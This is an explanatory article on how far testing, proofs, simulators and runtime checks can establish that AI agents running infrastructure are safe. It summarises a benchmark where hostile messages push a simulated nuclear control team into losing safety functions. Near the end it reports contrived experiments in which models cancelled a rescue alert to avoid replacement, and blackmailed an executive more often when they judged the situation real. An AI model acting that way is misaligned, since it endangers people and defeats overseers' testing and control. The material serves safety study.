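### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is a protective task that control equipment performs, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows. Each SIL sets a tolerable range for dangerous failures. The range is a probability per demand for functions that act only when something else has gone wrong, and a rate per hour for functions that work continuously.

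| SIL | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

(10⁻³ means one in 1,000.) The two columns on testing come from the calculation below, using the most lenient edge of each band. They are not part of the standard.

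A SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve, so the software can account for only part of the failures allowed. An agent that retimes traffic signals all day would fall under the hourly limits if engineers relied on it for safety. CISA and its partners advise against relying on language models for safety, but the SIL bands are still a useful benchmark for systems on which lives depend.

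### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a system with rate λ would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/λ

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million hours therefore takes 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years. A hundred copies running side by side would each need 3.4 years. The same reasoning applies when failures are counted per demand instead of per hour. If a function fails on one demand in 1,000, its probability of handling n demands without failure is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 3,000.

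These figures assume that the test produces no failures. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. If the engineers then repair the software, the result is a new program, and strictly speaking testing must start again from zero.

A long record without failures can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The UK's flight-plan software processed 15 million plans before its 2023 failure. By the same formula, that record supports a failure rate below one in 5 million plans. At roughly 3 million plans a year, the software could still fail every 20 months.

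### Why testing can't reach the strictest targets

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm the targets for systems such as flight controls. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Designers of life-critical systems aim for a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours.
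2. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and it fails when an input happens to trigger one. Inputs arrive more or less at random, so testers can treat failures as random events with a rate.
3. Measuring such a rate directly takes too long. At 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure on one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.
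4. Extrapolation doesn't save enough time. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the curve. For one program with real test data, the curve reaches the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.
5. Several versions of a program that vote on each answer could reach the target if they failed independently, but nobody can confirm independence at these rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million. Testers could watch for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was over 300 times safer than it is.

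That leaves two options, a less demanding target or no experimental measurement, and Butler and Finelli liked neither.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what could justify an engineer's confidence. They start from the premise that if a plant's owners express its other risks as numbers, they should do the same for its software and show that the software meets them. They also hold that running without failure is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. After t₀ hours without failure, the observer gives the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failure. After 1,000 such hours, the observer gives it a 50%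 chance of lasting another 1,000 and can be 95% sure only of the next 53 or so.

An observer who wants more confidence must therefore hold strong beliefs before testing begins, and the third premise is that such beliefs are hard to justify. By a similar calculation, a development method that has succeeded in ten out of ten attempts has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. Mechanical engineers have good reason to trust a design that differs only slightly from a proven one, but a small change to software can have large effects. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing plants so that they never need such reliable software. This was the approach in UK nuclear guidelines of the time, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software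 failed less than once in 10,000 demands.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can calculate failure probabilities for software in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Practitioners who reject such probabilities altogether therefore go too far. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) also rejected the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand that readers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. They found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices proves about a system's reliability.

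### What agents add to the problem

This work concerns conventional software, but its calculations treat the system as a closed box, so they also apply to an agent. They work even if the agent's output is random, because the formula estimates a probability of failure. But the formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same, and these assumptions are a problem for agents.

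Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure holds only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it to another. For an agent that reads dispatch records, the environment includes the abbreviations crews use and the way frightened people describe a street corner. The agent can also change its environment. If dispatchers learn that it fills in missing details, they may write shorter notes, and the earlier test results would then apply to a different environment from the one the agent works in.

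Major incidents are rare, so a realistic sample of dispatches contains few of them. Suppose one dispatch in 1,000 happens during a major incident such as a flood, and the agent gets one in five of those wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is 2 in 10,000, so it has a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. Engineers would then correctly conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 dispatches, even though it fails one time in five during major incidents. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 dispatches during major incidents, they would need to test it on 3,000 of those dispatches without a failure. A realistic sample would have to include about 3 million dispatches to contain that many.

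Updates limit how much evidence each version of a model can collect. Suppose a vendor replaces the model every three months and 100 cities run it around the clock. Each version collects about 219,000 hours of use. Even with no failures, that supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 1.4 per 100,000 hours, which is just above the most lenient limit for SIL 1. Counting earlier versions' hours as well would require some reason to think that the new model behaves like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary programs. They also pointed out that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Retraining could change a model's response to any input, not just the ones its developers wanted to fix. Rerunning old tests will catch some of these changes, but only on cases the tests already contain.

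### Faster tests and better use of evidence

Simulation can shorten testing. If an agent takes ten minutes to handle a simulated dispatch, 50 computers can run 3,000 dispatches in ten hours. A thousand copies running in real time could collect 3 million simulated hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, could reach their strictest target after 1.3 years of testing. A ten-minute agent run takes 6,000 times as long, so the same testing would take about 7,900 years on a single computer, but few infrastructure agents need to meet that target.

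Littlewood and Strigini noted that as computers became cheap enough for such tests, doubts shifted to the test equipment and the "oracle", the method that decides whether each answer was right. The oracle is a serious problem when testing an agent, because somebody has to decide whether sending the second-nearest ambulance was a mistake. The simulator also limits what the tests can prove. If there is a 2% chance that it omits a condition that makes the agent fail once in 50 demands, that possibility alone adds 0.02 × 0.02, or 4 in 10,000, to the expected failure rate, and more runs in the same simulator will not reduce it.

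Rare-event sampling addresses the shortage of emergencies by testing rare situations far more often than they occur, then weighting the results by how often each situation really happens. In the flood example, 3,000 ordinary dispatches and 3,000 during major incidents would give as much evidence as 3 million sampled at their real frequency. The method would have suited the flight-plan fault, since the specification mentioned duplicate waypoints and testers could have generated thousands of them. It can't cover emergencies that nobody has thought of, and the weight given to a kind of flood that has happened twice in thirty years is a guess.

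Engineers can also use earlier evidence without claiming more than they know, through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states one limited belief, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. Suppose she is 90% confident that an agent's probability of failure is at most one in 10,000 per demand. Before any tests, the average failure probability could be as high as about one in ten, because the agent might always fail in the remaining 10% of cases. After 3,000 demands without a failure, this worst-case average drops to about one in 9,000. If she had been only 50% confident, it would drop to about one in 5,000.

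This seems the most useful of these replies for moderate targets, but it helps less with strict ones. If the assessor is 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in a million demands, the same 3,000 tests lower the worst case only to about one in 70,000. She also needs grounds for the 90%, and it is hard to say what those would be for an agent whose model has just changed.

### Two layers of protection

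Since one component can't reach a very low failure rate, or testers can't show that it does, engineers usually add a second. In the earlier example of a closed road, the agent and its checking program each fail once in 1,000 runs. If they fail independently, testers could show a joint failure rate of one in a million with about 3,000 clean runs of each, instead of 3 million of the pair, though each would need a slightly lower failure rate than in the example.

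If 5% of each layer's failures have a shared cause, the chance that both fail is:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 5 in 100,000

Almost all of the combined failure probability comes from the first term, which covers failures the two layers share. If the shared proportion stayed at 5%, making both layers ten times more reliable would reduce the total only tenfold, not a hundredfold. Cutting the shared proportion to 1% would reduce the total to about 1 in 100,000. Giving the checker its own sensors, so that it doesn't rely on the agent's summary, may therefore improve safety more than making the checker more capable.

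Tests easily miss the shared failures. In 3,000 runs, each layer would fail about three times, and testers would have only a 14% chance of seeing both fail together. Usually they would see a few separate failures and have no reason to doubt that the layers were independent.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The 5% is an assumption. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of how often independently written programs fail together. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately to write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran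 all 27 versions on a million further cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference version.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Programs written at the two universities shared faults, so a common teacher doesn't explain the result. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

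This can happen even if the programmers never communicate. Littlewood and Strigini give another reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each program fails only on its own random tenth of the hard inputs. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

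Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result because they had studied only one problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Later experiments found that diversity improves reliability, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

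Language models have made N-version programming easier to try again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using them to generate many versions of a program. When one model checks another's decisions, the same question arises of whether both will fail on the same cases. Two models that learned from much of the same text may well do so, even if different companies trained them. Engineers can't infer the size of that overlap from Knight and Leveson's 1986 figures, so they have to measure it for each pair of models.

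### Mathematical guarantees

A proof could replace much of this testing, because it covers every case its assumptions allow, including untested ones. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed such an approach, called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the environment behaves and how actions affect it. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

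For example, suppose an agent that nobody understands controls the pump that fills a covered water tank 10 metres deep. In the world model, the pump raises the level by at most 0.2 metres a minute, and the level can't rise while the pump is off. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Every five minutes, a safety gate reads the level and, if it is above 9 metres, keeps the pump off until the next reading. If the level is at or below 9 metres, it can rise by at most one metre before the next reading, so it stays within 10. If the level is above 9 metres, the pump is off and the level can't rise. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the agent asks for.

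The proof holds only if the world model is accurate. If someone installs a stronger pump that adds 0.3 metres a minute, the level can reach 10.5 metres, even though the proof contains no mistake. Littlewood and Strigini considered this the more fundamental problem with proofs, since a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, not to the equipment itself. Engineers can check a pump's maximum flow against its design, but nothing comparable limits what a caller might say to an emergency agent, so a useful world model of dispatch would be far harder to justify.

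A specification can be incomplete. The tank's gate would pass an agent that never ran the pump, leaving the town with no water to fight a fire. Adding a minimum water level fixes that, but other choices have no technical answer, such as how much extra delay for one district is acceptable to save time in another. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on such guarantees, acknowledged that specifications matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*).

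The verifier can also be wrong, or check a proof about a version of the controller other than the one in service. Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce errors in proofs. By 2011 the tools had improved, but the two researchers complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. For a system as large as a power grid, a conventional proof that a neural network keeps it stable may be out of reach. Ammann's programme is pursuing certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. An AI system would search for a mathematical function that establishes stability, and a small trusted program would check it, so nobody would have to trust the AI system.

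The programme, also called Safeguarded AI, belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began with a plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within proven limits. ARIA promised quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Aviation's guarantees for software are weaker than this comparison suggests. Littlewood and Strigini quote civil aircraft guidance that set no numerical targets for software errors because none of the available methods of estimating them was trusted.

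In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and instead broaden its mathematical tools, because general AI models were improving so quickly. Ammann reports that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved £18 million to the tools. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

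The first uses are in cybersecurity, where formal proof has already been tested on real equipment. In an earlier US programme, verified software components, including an operating system's core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems that included a crewed helicopter. Energy, transport and other physical systems are meant to follow as the tools mature. As of May 2026, the current programme was due to end in late 2027, and Ammann had not yet decided whether to open another call for applications that year.

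## Simulator experiments with AI agents as operators

Researchers can put an agent in charge of a simulated power grid or chemical reactor and see what goes wrong without endangering anyone. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Most of their experiments had between ten and a few hundred runs, far too few to show that failures are rare. But the experiments do show which parts of an operator's work an agent can handle and how it fails.

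How much a simulator experiment proves depends on what the agent has to do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, ranks tests by realism. In the least realistic tests, a model answers questions in writing, and a high score shows only that it can produce plausible operational text. In more realistic tests, the agent chooses its own queries, acts inside a closed-off copy of a system, or works on a running testbed with noisy alerts and failing tools. The survey cites ITBench, a set of 94 IT-operations scenarios. In early ITBench results, agents completed 13.8% of the tasks that involved keeping services running and 25.2% of the security tasks.

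### One repair, step by step

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that repairs faults in two simulated plants. One plant is a mixing unit with four tanks, modelled on laboratory equipment in Hamburg. The other is a reactor in which coolant in a surrounding jacket removes the heat given off by a chemical reaction.

Suppose the reactor's cooling surfaces become fouled and pass less heat. The ordinary controller opens the coolant valve further and further until it reaches its limit, and the temperature keeps rising. The repair then runs as follows:

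1. A monitoring program compares the sensor readings with ranges from fault-free operation and reports a fault. This step uses statistics and no language model.
2. A language model reads an extract from a database that describes how the plant's parts, operating states and limits are connected. It chooses an operating state to aim for.
3. A second call to the model turns this plan into an action. For the reactor, the action is a set of new targets for temperature, liquid level and inflow. Here the model lowers the inflow, so that the reaction produces less heat.
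4. A digital twin simulates the proposal with the same fault present.
5. Conventional code checks the simulated result against fixed rules. It looks at whether the plant reached an acceptable state, how long that took, and whether any valve would have to move faster than it can.
6. If the proposal passes, the new targets go to the ordinary controllers. If it fails, the reason for the rejection goes into a new prompt and the model tries again.
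7. If the model finds no acceptable proposal in time, a conventional safety system takes over. In the reactor tests the limit was five retries.

The fouled reactor ends up stable but produces less.

Vyas and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models that were no longer new in 2026. On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini repaired the fault in all 50 runs (ten for each of five faults), and GPT-4o-mini did so in 41. The study's totals, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, apparently include ten runs without a fault. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The researchers counted every handover to the fallback controller as a failure, even if the plant kept running, so a failure does not mean there was an accident.

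Retries corrected slips but not misunderstandings. When the coolant valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries per run and succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and whenever its first proposal failed, so did the later ones. In another test, the mixing unit's main pump was worn, and the planning step had already chosen a state that avoided it. GPT-4o-mini switched on every device it needed but often switched on the worn pump too. Of the 184 devices it activated, 71 should have stayed off. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting the action step to devices that the plan permits.

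A complete repair took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and the model. That is fast enough for filling tanks, but the researchers rule out the method for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

GPT-4.1-mini completed 50 runs without a failure, which supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than about 6% of the time, provided that future faults resemble the five in the experiment. That condition is hard to meet. The researchers told the agents what the fault was, because they treated locating it as a separate problem, and the digital twin can test a proposal only against faults that somebody has modelled in advance. The experiment therefore did not test whether the agents could assess the situation themselves, and the London ambulance system and the Cruise car both failed because they acted on a wrong assessment of their situation.

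### Grid problems with a clear test of success

Several systems for power grids use a similar loop. Their twin is power-flow software, which calculates the voltages and line loads across a network. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a short run by GridDebugAgent, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent disconnected a line, as the test required, and the software showed excessive voltage at two points. The agent then lowered the generator settings, reran the calculation and found no violations.

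*Grid-Agent* (2025) reports that a team of agents resolved violations of this kind on standard test networks, including some with many violations at once. In *GridMind*, Jin and Kim (2025) had agents call conventional solvers to find efficient generator settings and to check what happens when one component fails. They got correct solutions with every language model they tried, and small models did about as well as large ones. This is not very surprising, because the solver does the arithmetic and the model only has to call it correctly.

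In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks and ran each AI model ten times. One task starts with a faulty computer model of a solar plant, the kind of model engineers review before a plant connects to the grid. The researchers had set four of its controller gains far too high. These numbers determine how strongly a controller reacts to an error. The solar model failed all eight quality tests, and in one of them the simulated plant stopped delivering power for about 19 seconds after a dip in voltage. The agent could change only the four gains and had five attempts.

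In the other task, the agent uses stored results from earlier simulations to estimate how severe each of ten possible short circuits would be, and simulates the three it ranks worst. It then tests where to install large rotating machines that steady the voltage. A random pick would find the right three short circuits once in 120 tries on average. Picking the three longest would miss the only one that destabilised the grid, which lasted 160 milliseconds, because three others lasted 180 or 200.

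| Model | Solar model repaired | Short circuits screened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.8 for repair, 4.7 for screening) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | not tested | 0 of 10 |

Opus and Sonnet usually fixed the solar model in one step by cutting all four gains to about a tenth. Haiku and Qwen failed the screening task mainly because they could not operate the simulation software, not because they misjudged the short circuits. The models that succeeded typically took six to twelve minutes.

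An agent that succeeds ten times out of ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%. The agents also made estimates before simulating. For one of the three worst short circuits, the typical estimates of all five models that completed the task were 15% to 36% too low, probably because the models worked from the same stored cases. The simulation then gave the correct figure, but an operator in a hurry might have only the estimate.

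In November, Tessitore (2026), who works for the Italian grid operator Terna, extended this family of tests with *TuneBench*, a task in which agents adjust a model until it reproduces measurements from real equipment. In the logs, the agents measure features of the response, such as how quickly an oscillation dies away, and connect each feature with particular settings.

### Searching for dangers under a limit

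Grid engineers check whether the network would survive the loss of any single component, and sometimes of any two. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the two-component check. It used a standard test grid with 39 connection points, whose 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 pairs. An agent could simulate only 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 most dangerous. A scoring program hidden from the agents calculated the results for all 1,035 pairs. It gave credit for a pair only if the agent had simulated it, to penalise agents that call a grid secure without doing the calculation.

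They repeated the test with eight variants of electricity demand and generation. On average, the agents and some simpler methods did this well:

| Method | Pairs simulated | Of the worst 20: found | Found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: pairs with the most heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fixed mixture of three rules | 80 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Command-R-35B | 19 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
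| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random choice | 80 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 28 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An engineer who relied on GPT-5.5's report would have missed 14 of the 20 worst pairs. The fixed rule that outperformed GPT-5.5 was available to every agent as a tool, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the best result in the table by requesting the ranked list and simulating its first 80 entries. Qwen3.5 followed a ranked list from a different tool, which worked badly on this grid. GPT-5.5's results also varied much more between variants than the fixed rule's, with a standard deviation of about four pairs, compared with half a pair for the rule.

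By a more lenient measure, the worst pair that GPT-5.5 found was on average 96% as severe as the worst pair that existed. This is only slightly better than random choice, which reached 93%.

The agents could also have changed the generators' output to make the worst failures less severe, but no language model tried to. This omission made little difference in this case, since a script that adjusted the output reduced the severity by only 8%.

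GPT-5.5 did much better at screening short circuits than pairs, perhaps because the researchers gave it more help with the short circuits. They supplied ten candidate short circuits and a seven-step procedure, but the agent had to work out its own strategy for screening more than a thousand pairs. If that explanation is right, a utility should use a fixed rule to search and the agent to investigate and write up what the rule finds. Stronger models released since these tests may search better, but they would have to outperform a rule that costs almost nothing to run.

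The weaker models also failed at basic procedure. Command-R found some severe pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. Mistral-Nemo stopped early and requested some simulations twice. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how well agents look up and analyse data about grid equipment, found a related weakness in more capable models. They did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several, and many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. A log showing that an agent retrieved the right reading is therefore weak evidence that the agent used it.

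### Defending industrial networks

Agents have done well at analysing attacks on OT. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an agent that ranked among the top ten in a 48-hour contest held by Dragos, an industrial-security company. Contestants analysed malware, searched recorded network traffic and reverse-engineered programs. The agent competed against human teams, so its ranking is more informative than a score on a test written for AI.

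A wrong answer in a contest loses points, but the defender of a working plant may have to decide whether to disconnect a controller that is running a pump and that an attacker might have taken over. The contest provides no evidence about such decisions. A project at Sandia National Laboratories is also limited to analysis. It uses language models to help utility operators detect threats and find their source, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026).

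### Hostile messages in a simulated control room

Prompt injection is a harder problem for an operator agent than for software that summarises documents. A summariser can in principle ignore every instruction in the text it reads, but an operator agent's job includes acting on messages, such as a maintenance team's request to shut down a pump or a grid operator's request for less power. The agent has to judge whether a message really comes from its stated sender and whether that sender may give the instruction.

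*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well teams of five agents withstand this kind of pressure in a simulated nuclear control room. A senior operator has the final say, two others run the reactor and turbine sides, a fourth does minor field tasks, and a fifth advises on safety. All five use the same language model. A simple program stands in for the human who must approve important actions.

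A separate attacking program sends the team up to ten messages per session and gets limited feedback on the effect of each. The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core, and stops as soon as one is lost. The experiment therefore measures an attack's success by the state of the simulated plant, and nobody has to judge what the agents wrote.

To compare four models on equal terms, the researchers recorded 149 hostile sessions and replayed them to each model. Two of the models also each faced 574 sessions in which the attacking program wrote new messages in response to the team's actions.

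| Model | Sessions lost, of 149 replayed | Lost by this model alone | Loss rate with new messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 | not tested |

The replayed sessions probably understate the danger. When the attacker could adapt, GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function about twice as often as in the replay, and Claude Haiku 4.5 more than four times as often. Haiku had the lowest loss rate in the replay but a higher rate than GPT-5.4-mini against the adaptive attacker, so the replay is a poor guide for choosing a model. The percentages are per hostile session, and nobody knows how many of those a real plant would face. At one a month, a 10% loss rate would mean losing a safety function about every ten months.

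At least one of the four models failed in 50 of the 149 replayed sessions, two or more failed in 13, and all four failed in none. If the models failed independently at the rates in the table, the expected counts would be about 55, nine and 0.02, so the absence of a joint failure of all four is unsurprising. The failures were close to independent, which is encouraging after Knight and Leveson's experience with separately written programs. This is a weaker result than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses, and 149 sessions could easily miss a weakness that all four share.

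If each action had needed the consent of all four models, none of the 149 sessions would have succeeded. Lee and colleagues call this an upper bound. An attacker who knew about such a panel would tailor messages to it. A panel also takes time, and one mistaken veto could delay an action the plant urgently needs, such as starting emergency cooling.

The experiments also tested protections around the agents. A set of ten checks, which included requiring a second person to agree to important actions, lowered GPT-5.4-mini's loss rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, but Haiku's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. With all ten checks on and the plant starting in a normal state, adding the safety adviser cut GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 15 in 72 sessions to one, while Haiku's rose from 24 to 31.

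GPT-5.4-mini's improvement with the adviser is too large to be due to chance. Both of Haiku's increases are small enough that they could be, so the experiment shows that these protections can fail to help a model but provides only weak evidence that they can harm it. The researchers want the largest effects confirmed with repeated runs.

In the logs, the adviser on Haiku's team often approved requests that the GPT-5.4-mini adviser vetoed. It ran on the same model as the operators, so its failure looks like a common-cause failure. An engineer would therefore have to measure a protection's success rate again after changing models.

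All four models are small or inexpensive, although Lee and colleagues call them frontier models. The largest models could have quite different loss rates.

### What the simulators leave out

A simulator contains only the physics its builders put in. The test with 1,035 pairs of failures calculates which lines overload but leaves out voltage limits, so a pair that looks harmless there could still cause a voltage collapse. Lee and colleagues describe their nuclear plant as an abstract, text-based simulator and limit their claims to how the agents coordinate under attack. Vyas and colleagues assume that the digital twin represents the plant well and expect to need wider safety margins where it doesn't.

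Experiments on physical equipment give an idea of how far predictions can be from real behaviour. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reactor-like rig at Texas A&M University, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, three connected loops of pipes and a digital twin. A neural network trained on the rig's data predicts its temperatures with a typical error of 1.42 °C. If these errors follow a bell curve and a safety check requires the predicted temperature to be at least 1 °C below the limit, the real temperature would exceed the limit about one time in four when the prediction only just passes. The rig's language model only analyses data and makes recommendations, and a conventional controller handles the safety interlocks.

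The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker as a dynamic testbed for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. The US government developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and announced it in July.

The agents may also perform better on the test grids than they would on a utility's own network, which would be new to them. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies keep many models of real equipment confidential, so researchers work with public ones. Engineers have published many papers about the 39-point grid, and language models have probably been trained on some of them.

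The simulators described here also lack people who react to the agent's mistakes the way London's ambulance crews did. In the nuclear simulation, a short program replaces even the human supervisor. It doesn't get tired, and no colleague can alert it when something looks odd. None of these experiments put an agent in charge of traffic signals or ambulances, and a good score on a power grid is little evidence of how an agent would deal with frightened callers.

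Finally, an agent may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a deliberately contrived scenario. An executive who planned to replace an AI model was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that would bring help. Most of the models tested cancelled the alert in at least some runs. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result does not show how current agents behave.

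A companion scenario gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail an executive. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If an infrastructure agent made the same distinction, simulator tests would overstate how well it behaves in service, and running more of them would not correct the error. A simulated control room contains plenty of clues that it is not real, such as a grid familiar from textbooks or a coolant leak that starts soon after every run begins.

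## Experiments on automatic checks of an agent's actions

If an agent can behave well in a simulator and differently in service, engineers need a protection that works however the agent behaves. In the usual design, the agent proposes each action and a separate, simpler program can refuse it. Engineers can argue for this design without understanding the agent, but only if the checking program has accurate information. Experiments in 2026 measured what happens when that information is inaccurate.

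### A simple controller behind a complex one

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one nobody can verify. They run the fast program first. A small verified program prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items, then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, and would be even if a person did the fast sorting.

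Physical equipment is harder to check, because there is often no quick way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's simplex architecture instead checks whether the command would leave the system in a state that a simple, trusted fallback controller can still handle. It allows any command that passes this test, even a poor one, and otherwise rejects the command and relies on the fallback controller. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex software for normal flight control and a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which by then had been in use for over 25 years. The 777 should always fly within the range that the older control laws can manage.

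An automatic check has to intervene well before a system reaches its limits, as the water-tank gate did, because a system that is still within its limits may already be unable to avoid crossing them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

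Hobbs and colleagues also describe a rescue in real service, in which an automatic system overruled a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

With this design, engineers don't have to verify the check again when the main controller changes, so a vendor could replace an agent's language model every three months without losing the evidence about the check. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a check should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes simplex as the protective layer for physical systems that use large general-purpose AI models.

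The check and the fallback controller now have to be trustworthy instead of the agent. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Malware could disable all three parts if they share a computer, so *S3A* (2012) puts the check and the fallback on separate hardware. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe.

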